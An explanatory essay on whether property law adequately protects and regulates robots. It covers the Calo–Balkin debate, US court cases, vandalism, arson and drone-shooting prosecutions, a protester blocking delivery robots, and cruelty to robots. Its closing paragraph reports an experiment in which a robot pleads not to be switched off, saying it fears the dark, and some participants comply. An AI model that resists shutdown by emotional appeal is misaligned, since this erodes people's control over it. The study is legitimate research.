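# Is Property Law Adequate for Protecting and Regulating Robots?

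## What does it mean for a robot to be property?

A robot is a machine, such as a factory arm, delivery cart, drone or driverless car, that senses its surroundings, selects actions by computation and acts physically on the world. In almost every legal system, a robot is a thing that somebody owns. Someone who smashes a delivery robot therefore wrongs the company that owns it, and a pedestrian knocked down by the robot can sue only a human being or a company, not the robot.

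The same rule covers hammers, lorries and dishwashers. Lawyers have begun to ask whether it works for machines whose behaviour nobody specifies in detail and which some people treat as companions. Some would keep the rule and fix particular doctrines around it. Others want an intermediate status, a legal category that gives a robot some, but not all, of the rights, duties or capacities of a person.

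### Persons and things

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and bear duties. It can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Every human being is a legal person, even a newborn who cannot make contracts for itself, and so is a company, which has no body or mind. Legal personhood therefore does not depend on intelligence, and a robot would not acquire it simply by becoming more capable, because a legislature or a court would have to grant it.

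If a robot is property, people can hold rights over it, but it has none of its own. Its owner may use it, lend it, sell it, reprogram it or scrap it, and may stop others from interfering with it. The robot cannot own the battery it runs on or keep what it earns. When the US Treasury received a proposal that manufacturers should pay income tax when they replaced workers with robots, it answered that "inanimate objects are not required to file income tax returns". A robot also cannot sue or be sued. Its owner has the claim if a vandal wrecks it, and anyone whose fence it wrecks has a claim against a person, not against the robot.

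Most limits on ownership come from other parts of the law. A car's owner may not drive it through a red light, and a drone's owner has to obey aviation rules. A state can regulate in great detail how people build, sell and use a thing without making it a legal person. The owner also doesn't always control the robot. The maker (the company that designs or produces the robot or its software) may change the robot's behaviour with an update, and the operator (whoever runs it in the world) may be renting it.

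### Property, crime and tort

Discussions of robots often conflate three bodies of law. Property law determines who owns a thing and who may control it, criminal law determines what the state punishes, and tort law determines who must compensate whom for civil wrongs.

Suppose a teenager kicks a delivery robot into the road, where it hits a cyclist and breaks her wrist. Property law determines which company owns the robot. A prosecutor may charge the teenager with damaging it. The cyclist may sue the teenager in tort, and perhaps the company or the maker as well if the robot should have braked. A criminal court could acquit the teenager and a civil court could still order him to pay, because criminal courts demand stronger proof. Calling the robot property settles the question of ownership but does much less to settle criminal or tort liability. It means the robot itself can't be a defendant,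 but the court must still decide which people or companies are responsible.

Courts use a handful of concepts to make that choice. Most crimes require *mens rea*, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. In tort, the usual basis of liability is negligence, causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product. In the United States, the injured buyer can often recover from them without proving carelessness, but only from someone in the business of selling such products. US courts have also generally confined the doctrine to tangible goods. An encyclopedia that is wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous, for example, is not a defective product under this doctrine. Whether software counts as a product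 therefore matters a good deal for robots.

### Why robots strain the division

*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) is the most influential account of the difficulty. Calo observes that the law tends to distinguish only between individuals and tools. In his example, if a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the court presumes that the warehouse owner was careless, since barrels do not usually fall out of carefully run warehouses. If a man jumps out, the court asks whether he was acting within the scope of his employment. It is not obvious which approach a court should take to a robot. The barrel rule also requires the victim to show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever hit her, but control of a robot may be shared among its owner, its maker and several programmers.

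Calo traces the trouble to three features of robots, the first of which is embodiment: robots give software the capacity to do physical harm. US courts had long refused most claims for purely financial loss caused by faulty programs, which is why people don't think of suing when a word processor destroys a manuscript. In 1996 Congress went further and shielded internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Both protections made sense while only information was at stake. But bugs in a robot's software can injure people, and the rule against claims for financial loss does not cover physical injury. Inspection also helps less with a robot than with a ladder, since small differences in code may make two physically identical robots behave quite differently.

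Calo uses "emergence" to mean useful behaviour that nobody planned in detail. He prefers it to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine intends something. Suppose a robot sent to deliver a parcel takes a route or uses a method that no one expected, and badly injures someone on the way. A criminal court may find no intent, knowledge or recklessness in the owner. A tort court asks whether the owner should have foreseen the danger, and may decide that the owner should not have been expected to. There is then a victim but no perpetrator, which is awkward for a court because the buyer may have wanted the robot precisely for its ability to find solutions that no programmer had written down.

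Calo uses "social valence" to mean people's tendency to treat robots as social actors. He cites experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, whose subjects did not think of robots as alive but attributed mental states to them and found it hard to cause them discomfort. In Iraq, a soldier ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. US tort law compensates people who are hurt rescuing other people, but not those who are hurt rescuing their own possessions, including pets. Calo asks whether that rule can survive when people's attachment to a robot is deep and predictable. Makers often design robots to encourage this attachment, because lifelike machines are more engaging.

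Calo concludes from these features that the law may be about to create a new category, "halfway between person and object", and will have to make room for it. He is wary of granting full personhood. He imagines a conscious machine that claims two rights humans have, to reproduce and to vote. If it reproduces by copying itself, it can manufacture an electorate, so the state would have to deny it one of them. Calo did not expect human-level artificial intelligence in the foreseeable future. That forecast looks weaker now, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

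Only one of the three features, though, bears directly on the line between persons and things. Tort law has always dealt with dangerous objects, as Calo says, so embodiment mainly calls into question the special protection that software has enjoyed. Emergence makes it harder to establish fault, but a legislature could address that by changing the liability rules while still treating the robot as a thing. The case for a category halfway between person and thing rests mostly on the third feature, how people respond to robots.

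### Balkin's reply

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, replied to Calo the same year in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He admires Calo's list of problems but denies that any feature of a technology is essential to it. He argues that the features that stand out depend on how people use the technology and which rules are already in force, both of which keep changing. He notes that thirty years earlier, people might have said that the essential feature of a mobile phone was making calls away from home.

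Balkin applies the point to each of the three features. Physical harm by robots looks special to American lawyers because judges and Congress had earlier limited claims for the other kinds of harm that software does. Unforeseen behaviour looks special because it is hard to handle under existing doctrine. People respond socially to programs that merely talk, projecting life onto them as they do onto robots, so he declines to draw a sharp line between robots and AI agents (software that takes actions itself to pursue a task).

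Balkin proposes a "substitution effect" in place of social valence. People let a robot stand in for a person or an animal in some settings and for some purposes, much as they use margarine in place of butter, but they seldom mistake it for a living thing. They withdraw the status when it no longer suits them. Balkin expects owners to be just as opportunistic in court, claiming the rights in whatever their machines create but pleading unpredictability when the machines defame someone or destroy property.

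This disagreement affects whether a legislature should give all robots a single legal status. If robots have stable characteristics, it can write one status and expect it to last. If Balkin is right, a status drafted around today's machines will soon fit badly, and courts do better to ask in each field which human being or company should bear the loss. The two views overlap, since Calo also considers an ad hoc approach, in which a court might treat a robot as more like a person when it calculates damages and as a tool when it applies agency law. Balkin's argument against enacting a single status seems stronger, because a halfway category would give opportunistic litigants another label to use only when it helps them.

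### How US courts have sorted robots

Courts have had to classify robots for longer than the academic debate suggests. In *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) reviews half a century of decisions and draws nine case studies from them. In many of the disputes, the result would have been the same if the robot had been a lawnmower or a lamp, but in a few it depended on what the court thought a robot was.

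One case concerned the *Central America*, a steamship that sank in 1857 about 160 miles off Charleston. The Columbus-America Discovery Group, a salvage company, wanted to keep competitors away from the wreck. Judge Kellam (1990) recounts in *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. Sailing Vessel* that the suit began in May 1987. It named the wreck itself as defendant, since maritime law lets a claimant sue a vessel. To exclude its rivals, the company had to show possession, which salvors normally did by sending down divers. Because this wreck lay nearly a mile and a half below the surface, the company had sent robots instead.

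The court accepted that a salvor could take possession of a wreck through robots, and called this "telepossession." According to Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016), the salvor had to locate the wreck, produce live images of it, place a robot nearby that could manipulate objects there, and intend to exercise control. The robot provided the cameras and the means of handling objects, while the company had the intent and gained the resulting rights. The division between persons and things worked well here, partly because people directed the machine throughout. The intent requirement would be much harder to apply if a submersible searched the seabed by itself and found a wreck its owner had never heard of.

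In a Maryland tax case, the court relied more heavily on its view of what robots are. The state wanted to tax food sales at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants, where life-sized mechanical puppets sang every few minutes, under a statute that covered places offering "a performance". Judge Weant (1987), in *Comptroller of Treasury v. Family Entertainment Centers of Essex, Inc*, ruled for the restaurants. He used a dictionary definition of a performance as an exhibition of skill, and reasoned that a pre-programmed robot can no more perform a piece of music than a jukebox can, because it has no skill and leaves no room for spontaneous human error. This reasoning fits the puppets but might not apply to a machine that improvised. The statute also did not clearly separate people from machines, since Maryland courts had already held that a live seven-piece band playing in the background at a cocktail party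 was not performing either.

In 1958 a customs court had to decide whether an imported walking toy robot represented something animate, which would make it a doll and lower the duty. According to Calo's *What the Past of Robotics Law Says About Its Future*, the court distinguished between a robot, which represents a human being, and the toy, which represented only a robot.

Judges also use robots as a metaphor, for instance to discredit a witness whose testimony sounded mechanical. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo (2017) finds that these opinions share an image of the robot as a machine that looks and acts like a person but has no discretion, and he argues that this image is increasingly out of date. He also reports the opposite worry from the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart, who want courts to treat robots firmly as tools and warn against the "Android Fallacy"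 of treating a machine differently merely because it resembles a person. Both warnings can be right, because a court can accept that a robot will surprise its owner and still hold that it is a thing.

### Four tests of adequacy

Neither the resemblance of robots to people nor the age of the rule settles whether property law is good enough for them. A better way to judge it is by results, with four questions that apply equally to any status that might replace ownership:

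1. Does the law protect what deserves protection?
2. Does it compensate the people whom robots injure?
3. Does it assign responsibility to someone whom a court can hold to it?
4. Does it reward safe design?

On the first question, the owner's investment plainly counts, but it is debatable whether anything about the robot itself does. The second question concerns money as well as rights, because a winning claim is worth little against a defendant who cannot pay. Balkin's list of candidates matters for the third, since the owner, operator, retailer, hardware designer and programmer may each blame the others. The fourth concerns the next machine, and whether a maker that spends more on safety ends up better off than one that does not.

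A rule that works well on one question can work badly on another. Strict liability for makers would help injured people who could never prove carelessness, but Balkin warns that it may stifle innovation in a young field. The lost innovations could include safer robots.

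## What happens to someone who damages, steals or blocks a robot?

Someone who attacks a robot commits an offence against its owner, usually the same one as someone who attacks a parked car. Prosecutors and owners rely on laws much older than robots, and those laws mostly measure the wrong by what the owner lost. This works well enough when someone breaks a sensor, but less well when the robot is a car with a passenger inside, or when a protester blocks a robot without damaging it.

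### The offences and the civil claims

Deliberately damaging someone else's property is a crime almost everywhere, though the name varies: vandalism in California, criminal mischief in Pennsylvania and Florida, criminal damage in England. Setting fire to a robot is arson, which carries heavier sentences because fire spreads. Taking someone else's robot with the intent to keep it is theft. Prosecutors have to prove that the robot belonged to someone else, but they do not have to prove anything about its abilities. Cruelty laws, which protect animals even from their owners, do not cover machines.

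The owner can also sue. Trespass to chattels is the tort of interfering with another person's goods. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, the defendant is liable only if he damages the goods, takes them from the owner or deprives the owner of their use for a substantial time. Someone who tips over a delivery robot and cracks its lid commits this tort. Conversion is a more serious interference, in which the defendant treats the goods as his own, for example by carrying the robot home and selling its battery. A court can make him pay the goods' full value.

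A criminal court can also order restitution, which requires the offender to repay the owner as part of the sentence. The owner does not have to sue to get this order.

### How repair cost sets the charge

California grades vandalism by the cost of the damage and has no separate grade for robots. If the damage comes to $400 or more, prosecutors may charge a felony, which can bring up to three years in custody. Below $400, the offence is normally a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in jail. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Convicted for Vandalizing Cars in the Mission District* reports that a jury convicted a man under the same section, on two counts below the $400 line, for vandalising two ordinary cars.

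Walker Quinn's case shows how the $400 line applies to robots. In August 2025 prosecutors accused Quinn of attacking four Waymo driverless taxis. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025), he dived onto the bonnet of one car on 4 July and put a traffic cone over its sensors. On 29 July he allegedly damaged the tyres and mirror of a second car and the roof sensor and a wiper of a third. On 11 August he allegedly stamped on the windscreen of a fourth until it caved in, with a passenger inside. Prosecutors charged three counts of vandalism for damage above $400 and one for damage below it. They also alleged that Quinn was already on release in other felony cases, one of which involved a damaged Waymo. SFist's *Guy Seen Climbing Atop Waymo and Vandalizing It Charged* (2025) described all four counts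 as felonies, but the subsection that prosecutors cited for the lesser count is a misdemeanour even for someone with earlier vandalism convictions.

A year earlier the San Francisco District Attorney (2024) had charged Ronaile Burton with 17 counts of vandalism, each for damage above $400, over attacks on Waymo cars between 24 and 26 June 2024. In a separate case prosecutors alleged that Burton had stabbed the tyres of Waymos travelling in a convoy of three. Cameras on the cars recorded every incident. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles 24-072* (2024) also lists human-driven vehicles among the alleged targets: an overdue rental car, the tow truck that came to collect it and five occupied vehicles. Burton pleaded not guilty, and a judge ordered Burton held without bail. Both prosecutors' announcements predate any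 trial, so they establish what the state alleged and which law it chose, not what either defendant did.

Waymo later sued Burton for about $22,000 for damage to 19 cars, or nearly $1,200 a car. Replacing a slashed tyre on an old hatchback might well cost less than $400. A dollar threshold therefore means a heavier punishment for the same act when the machine is more expensive. The same is true of a luxury car, but robots make the problem worse because their sensors, which are among their most expensive parts, are on the outside where anyone can reach them.

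The $400 line can also make repeated abuse look trivial. Kiwibot, a startup, ran delivery robots at the University of California, Berkeley. Wilkins reports in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* that about 1,600 of its first 80,000 deliveries there involved vandalism, or one in fifty. Each robot cost $2,500, so destroying one would exceed the $400 line, but kicking one over may only delay a delivery and require a staff visit. A company that suffers hundreds of small incidents will probably find few of them worth reporting to the police, though together they may determine whether it stays in business.

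### Arson, theft and a police robot

On the evening of 10 February 2024, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown. People broke its windows and sprayed it with graffiti, and somebody destroyed it by putting a lit firework inside. Police estimated the crowd at 10 to 15 people but identified only one suspect, a 14-year-old boy. St. Clair (2024), in *San Francisco police identify teen suspected in Waymo autonomous vehicle arson case*, found no sign of other arrests. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson Update 24-034* (2024), officers searched the boy's home in March and the district attorney filed charges. The juvenile probation department then had to decide whether to arrest him or let him come to court from home. California keeps most juvenile proceedings confidential, so the result may never become public.

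Arson law takes more account of people nearby than vandalism law does. In California, burning someone else's property carries up to three years in prison, burning an inhabited building up to eight, and setting a fire that causes great bodily injury up to nine. Federal law can be harsher. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a man named Moses received the mandatory minimum of five years for a politically charged arson in Arizona, after prosecutors stressed the danger to emergency crews. That case didn't involve a robot, but the federal arson statute covers vehicles used in interstate commerce and might well apply to a robotaxi.

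The seriousness of a theft charge depends on the value of the whole robot. In California, stealing property worth more than $950 is grand theft, and most delivery robots cost more than that. In Los Angeles in 2023, two men tried and failed to steal a sidewalk robot belonging to Serve Robotics, which delivers food for Uber Eats. The company gave police the robot's video, and the courts convicted both men. Robots are risky to steal because they may film the thief and transmit their location.

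In *Man Shoots Robot, Gets Charged with Vandalism*, Ackerman describes how police in Ohio surrounded the home of Michael Blevins, who had reportedly made threats and fired a gun indoors. When negotiators could not persuade him to come out, a highway patrol team sent in a state-owned robot to find him, and he allegedly shot it with a pistol. He was reportedly charged with vandalism of government property, a fifth-degree felony with a fine of up to $2,500. If he had shot an officer, the charge would have been attempted murder or worse. Ackerman regards that difference as the reason for having police robots at all, since shooting one costs only money. It is also a good reason to be careful about raising the penalty for shooting a robot close to the penalty for shooting a person.

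### What the owner can recover

Waymo filed its first civil suits over damaged cars in 2024, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*. It sought $22,000 in compensation from Burton and $66,000 in punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to cover a loss. The other suit accused Konstantine Piterman of deliberately ramming his Tesla into the back of a Waymo and sought about $46,000 in compensation and $137,000 in punitive damages. According to Dodds's *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis*, Waymo also wanted Piterman to take down a social media post that blamed the Waymo for the crash. Waymo called the post defamatory. This claim concerned the company's reputation, because a car has no reputation in law.

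Winning such a case does not guarantee payment. Davis Vanguard's *Court Watch* (2025) describes a woman in San Francisco who had vandalised a shop. In a plea deal, the judge reduced her felony charge to a misdemeanour and ordered restitution of several thousand dollars, then excused her from paying because she could not afford it. Lawyers call defendants who cannot pay judgment-proof. Waymo can sue such a person for triple damages and still collect nothing, though a large company may find the suit worth bringing as a warning to others.

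A Texas lawsuit raises the harder question of how much a robot is worth. Rizzbot is a humanoid robot with a large online following that wanders around Austin telling jokes. FOX 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed* reports that the livestreamer IShowSpeed punched it and put it in a headlock in a video that has since passed 780,000 views. Its owner, Social Robotics, declared the robot a total loss and sued for the cost of replacing it and for missed bookings, including an appearance on an American football programme. Each robot costs more than $15,000 to build. The company's lawyer, Joel Levine, argues that Texas law never anticipated a robot with a personality and followers.

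That overstates the gap. In 2016 the Texas Supreme Court let the owner of a destroyed tow truck recover damages for the loss of its use until the owner could get a replacement. Social Robotics can make the same kind of claim if it can prove what the bookings were worth. The company also had a Rizzbot performing again soon afterwards, which suggests that the character keeps its following when one body is lost. Ordinary property damages can cover the earnings lost in the meantime.

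### When the robot is an aircraft

On paper, the law protects a drone far more than a robot on wheels. Under federal law (18 U.S.C. § 32), anyone who wilfully damages, destroys or disables an aircraft in flight in the United States faces up to 20 years in prison. The legal definition of an aircraft covers practically any device built to fly. Above the Law points out that this definition does not distinguish drones from airliners, and that the Federal Aviation Administration interprets it the same way.

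Someone who wrecks a $2,500 Kiwibot delivery robot in Berkeley commits ordinary vandalism, which carries a maximum sentence of three years. Someone who does $2,500 of damage to a delivery drone in flight may commit a federal felony with a maximum nearly seven times as long, even though the owner loses the same amount and both machines may be delivering food with no one aboard.

One reason to protect aircraft more strictly is that they can kill people on the ground if they fall. But Congress wrote the statute for aircraft with people in them, and it applies whether or not the attacker endangered anyone. The next section, § 33, covers commercial motor vehicles and also carries up to 20 years in prison, but the prosecutor must prove that the attacker meant to endanger people on board or recklessly disregarded human life. Smashing an occupied robotaxi might therefore violate § 33 if the car counts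 as being used in interstate commerce, but smashing an empty one in a deserted car park would not.

People who shoot down drones have seldom faced anything near the federal maximum penalty, because federal prosecutors have mostly left these cases to the states. In Minnesota, Travis Winters allegedly shot down a $1,900 drone whose operator was filming a poultry plant. According to Above the Law, the state charged him with criminal damage to property and reckless discharge of a weapon.

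Two cases from the same Florida county show the gap between the maximum penalty and the penalty imposed. In June 2024, Dennis Winn admitted to shooting a drone that was making a mock delivery for Walmart near his home, according to the sheriff's office. The drone returned to the shop with a bullet hole in its cargo, and its crew put the damage at $2,500. *Walmart's latest challenge with its drone delivery system* (Rogelberg, 2024) lists three state charges: shooting at an aircraft, criminal mischief causing more than $1,000 of damage, and firing a gun in a public or residential place. The label "aircraft" mattered here too, because the first charge has no equivalent for a sidewalk robot.

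Winn believed that drones were spying on him. His lawyer said that this one had hovered low over his land for a long time and that Winn had acted lawfully. The law on low flights is unsettled. In *United States v. Causby*, a 1946 case about planes passing at 83 feet, the Supreme Court held that a landowner's rights extend to the air immediately above the land. The drone Winn shot at was at about 75 feet. But the ruling gave Causby a right to compensation from the government, and it did not give landowners a right to shoot at aircraft.

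Wendell Goney shot down a sheriff's drone in July 2021 while deputies were using it to search for burglars. He said that people had harassed him with drones and that he hadn't known this one belonged to the police. Reason's *Florida Man Sentenced to 4 Years in Federal Prison* reports that prosecutors first charged him with destroying law enforcement property and with possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. They dropped the property charge when he agreed to plead guilty to the firearm charge. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay more than $29,000 to replace the drone. Goney had about 23 earlier felony convictions, and the sentencing guidelines recommended 77 to 96 months for the firearm offence, so his prison term doesn't show what sentence someone would normally receive for shooting down a drone.

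### What the repair bill leaves out

Passengers are the most obvious omission. Prosecutors mentioned the passenger when they described Quinn's attack on the windscreen, but every count they announced was for vandalism. The grade of each count depended on the cost of the damage and on his record, so the passenger's presence did not affect it. KQED reports that people were also riding in some of the cars that Burton allegedly attacked.

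A robotaxi that stays still when someone is touching it protects pedestrians, but it also lets any pedestrian trap the passenger. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) records that two men stopped a Waymo in San Francisco in May 2026 and smashed it while a passenger, Sherman Watson, sat inside. The car reportedly stayed where it was after one of them grabbed the bumper, whereas a human driver might have reversed away.

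Existing law can deal with attacks on robots that also threaten or endanger people, if prosecutors use it. Deliberately confining a person is false imprisonment, and threatening or striking one is assault. In English law, criminal damage ordinarily carries at most ten years in prison, but the maximum is life if the offender intended to endanger life or was reckless about doing so. The danger has to come from the damage. In *R v Steer*, a man fired a rifle at the windows of a house. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for the aggravated offence, and the House of Lords upheld that decision because any danger came from the bullets, not from the broken glass. Shooting at an empty delivery robot in a crowded street would therefore not qualify, although stamping a windscreen in on a passenger might.

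Attacks on robots also interrupt services. Fortune (2025) reported that at least six Waymo cars were damaged, some of them burned out, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025. Waymo then stopped its cars from driving into the downtown protest area (404 Media, *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood*). Residents who had planned to ride home did not own the cars and would have little prospect of suing for the inconvenience. The same is true of a business owner who waits longer for the police because somebody has shot down a police drone. In Goney's case, restitution paid for a new drone but did not cover the interrupted search.

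German law has a separate offence for disrupting public transport or a public safety service by damaging its equipment. It carries up to five years in prison, compared with two for ordinary property damage. It is debatable whether a private robotaxi fleet would count as public transport, but a police robot is more likely to be covered. The advantage of such an offence is that it applies equally to a robot, a signal box and a bus, because it depends on the service the public loses.

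Bystanders may be in the most danger. After the Chinatown fire, Mayor London Breed warned that flames could have spread through tightly packed buildings, according to KTVU's *Waymo autonomous vehicle vandalized, set on fire in San Francisco*. In Winn's case, FLYING's *Florida Man Arrested on Charges of Shooting Walmart Delivery Drone* reports that the bullet passed over other homes and that a small child was playing nearby.

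Calo raises the case of an attacker who aims at a robot and hits a person. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, if Alice shoots at Bob and hits Carol, the law treats her as having meant to shoot Carol. Criminal courts generally do not transfer intent from property to people, so if Alice shoots at a robot and hits Carol, prosecutors cannot rely on her intent to destroy the robot. They have to show that she was reckless or careless towards the people around it. Tort law is less settled. The American scholar William Prosser argued that intent can transfer among several old torts, including trespass to chattels and battery (harmful contact with a person), which would make Alice's shot a battery. Others would limit the doctrine to torts against people.

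Giving robots some of the status of a person would let intent transfer more easily, but this is a weak reason to do so, because rules against endangering people already protect Carol, whatever Alice was aiming at. Carol can sue for negligence, and a prosecutor who can show that Alice fired into a busy street will seldom have trouble proving recklessness. Florida's charge against Winn for firing in a residential area did not require anyone to be hit.

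### Standing in a robot's way

Police in Philadelphia had to deal with a protester who blocked delivery robots but caused no repair costs. Uber Eats began delivering food there in March 2026 with sidewalk robots made by Avride. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications at the University of Pennsylvania, repeatedly stood in front of them to protest what she saw as the replacement of human couriers. She had done this for months before anyone called the police, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026).

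On 14 October, Marvin left a flu-shot appointment, saw a robot and stood in its path. Officers asked her to step aside so that it could finish its delivery, and arrested her when she repeatedly refused. Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026) reports that the police had responded to a call about "criminal mischief involving a robot". Criminal mischief is Pennsylvania's offence of damaging property, but nothing was damaged. Marvin instead received a criminal violation notice for disorderly conduct, an offence against public order.

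Marvin told KYW Newsradio (*Retired Penn professor arrested for blocking delivery robot says she won't stop*, 2026) that she would fight the ticket. She argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech and assembly, covers a protest on a public sidewalk. She was promising to block a robot again when CNN covered the case on 31 October (Sottile, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, 2026). "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did," she said. The press had not reported any ruling on her defence by then.

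Marvin has legal rights and the robot has none, so her dispute is with the companies that run it and the officers who ordered her to move. Property law would not help those companies much. A claim for trespass to chattels looks weak because Marvin did not touch the robot, and a few minutes' delay is hardly a substantial loss of use. A protester who disables a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, as activists in San Francisco did in 2023, is easier to sue because she touches the car and may put it out of service for longer. But the protester may leave no physical damage to support a vandalism charge.

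Disorderly conduct is not an easy fit either. Pennsylvania's statute requires intent to cause public inconvenience, annoyance or alarm, or recklessness about causing it. It covers only particular kinds of conduct, such as fighting, making unreasonable noise and creating a hazardous condition that "serves no legitimate purpose". Marvin says she takes care to leave room for human pedestrians. If the state statute governs her case, a court may have to decide whether delaying one company's robot inconveniences the public, and whether political protest is a legitimate purpose. Pennsylvania's treatment of delivery robots as pedestrians for some purposes may complicate the answer.

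The constitutional argument also has limits. The First Amendment protects Marvin's right to stand on the sidewalk with a placard and denounce Uber, but it does not generally entitle a protester to block other people's movements. The police would probably have intervened if she had spent months stepping in front of human couriers with handcarts. But a courier could have walked around her or argued back, whereas the robot stopped and its operator benefited from a police order to clear the way.

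### Special penalties for attacking robots

In the American cases described here, prosecutors used general laws on property, firearms and public order, except where a drone counted as an aircraft. No case relied on an offence written for attacks on sidewalk robots, robotaxis or police robots. California's most recent robotaxi law, Senate Bill 1246, penalises the companies rather than people who attack their cars. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and from 2028 it requires stronger support from operators, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

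Supporters of a special offence could argue that robots work alone in public, cannot defend themselves and are easy to abuse for an online audience. Billy Penn (2026) reports that within three weeks of the Philadelphia launch, videos showed people sitting on the robots, spraying them with graffiti and kicking one over. A heavier penalty might deter some of this abuse and encourage companies to deploy useful robots in places they would otherwise avoid.

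Research on why people kick robots gives this argument only modest support. In Lindsay Ouellette's doctoral experiments, participants had the chance to kick a robot. Some faced a malfunctioning machine, and some could earn $100. To her surprise, the money encouraged kicking far more than the malfunction did. Giving the robot human features did not protect it, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments Calo relied on, where people were reluctant to cause a robot discomfort. If attackers respond to rewards, they may respond to penalties too. But participants paid to kick a robot in an experiment face no police or owner, so the result is little help in judging how large a penalty would need to be. Ouellette's adviser, Donald Hantula, thinks that many of the vandals would otherwise be damaging bus stops and street signs. If so, there is little reason to punish them more for choosing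 a robot.

The main objection to special penalties is that they would favour companies over the people who share the street with their machines. Burton's public defender, Adam Birka-White, accused prosecutors of "punishing poor people at the behest of corporations" and pointed out that Waymo was under federal investigation over safety. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied in effect that destroying other people's property is a crime whoever owns it. That reply supports enforcing the ordinary law, but it would be a poor argument for punishing damage to a robotaxi more severely than the same damage to an individual's car.

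The objection is even stronger for blocking a robot. After Marvin's arrest, Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, asked who is responsible for making sure that privately owned robots have room to move if they need unimpeded access to public infrastructure. Making it a crime to obstruct a robot would put that responsibility on everyone else. Unless the legislature drafted the offense carefully, it could cover a wheelchair user who cannot get out of the way as well as a protester who refuses to move. It would also take some of the pressure off operators to build robots that can handle crowded sidewalks.

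The federal statute on motor vehicles is a better model for a legislature that wants to close the gaps left by relying on repair cost, because liability under it depends on whether the attacker put people in danger. A similar offence would protect the passenger in a stationary robotaxi, the child playing under a drone and a bus driver. Kicking a delivery robot would still be treated as property damage and judged by the cost of repair.

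## Should the law protect a robot from its own owner?

Property law protects an owner's interest in his robot, not the robot itself. The ordinary property offences do not normally apply when he attacks it, because the damaged property has to be someone else's. He can therefore take a lifelike companion robot home and burn its face while it begs him to stop, without committing a crime or wronging anyone in tort. He may break another law if he puts people at risk. England's aggravated offence of criminal damage, for example, covers a person's own property.

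### The model of animal cruelty law

People can own animals too, but they cannot treat them as they like. California punishes anyone who maliciously tortures or kills an animal, including its owner. *The Almost People* (Ozturk, 2022) compares the rules in three European countries. German law forbids causing an animal pain, suffering or harm without reasonable cause. Italy punishes people who kill or injure animals cruelly or unnecessarily, and Ireland bans inflicting unnecessary suffering on them. A legislature could likewise restrict what owners do to their robots and still treat robots as property.

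Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made the best-known case for protecting robots from their owners in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). She argues that animal cruelty laws depend more on how people feel about an animal than on its biology. Many Americans object to eating horses but not cows, and few people cared about saving whales until they heard recordings of whale song. Ozturk finds that the three European systems give most protection to animals that look or react like people. If these laws are based on sympathy, a robot's lack of feelings need not exclude it from protection.

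That explains only part of cruelty law. As Ozturk notes, the German statute also covers octopuses and crabs, and few people identify with crabs. In England, ministers may extend the Animal Welfare Act 2006 to a new kind of invertebrate only on scientific evidence that it can feel pain or suffer. Sympathy may explain which animals attract a campaign, but legislators wrote these laws to prevent suffering. Copying them for robots that feel nothing would require a different justification.

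### Does cruelty to robots spread?

Darling takes hers from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people owe no duties to animals because animals are not rational. Kant nevertheless condemned a man who shoots his dog once it is too old to work, because the man damages his own capacity for kindness and becomes harder towards people. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the version for robots that look and behave as if they were sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain:

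1. If people regularly treat such robots badly, they become more likely to treat human beings badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat human beings badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating such robots badly.

The case for a criminal ban needs the further premise that the ban would prevent enough harm to justify policing what people do at home with their own belongings. The argument also depends on the first premise, which is a factual claim, but most of the experiments test only the weaker claim that people are reluctant to hurt robots or disapprove when others do.

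People are often reluctant to harm robots. In an early workshop, Darling let groups play with Pleos, robot baby dinosaurs, for about 45 minutes and then told them to destroy the toys. Flattery reports that everyone refused. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, one man eventually hit a Pleo with a hatchet, and the room fell silent. *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015) found that people with more empathic concern hesitated longer before striking a small robot, especially if it was introduced with a story.

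In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave 85 people, nearly all of them students, ten minutes with a small humanoid robot and then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot begged to stay on and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for it.

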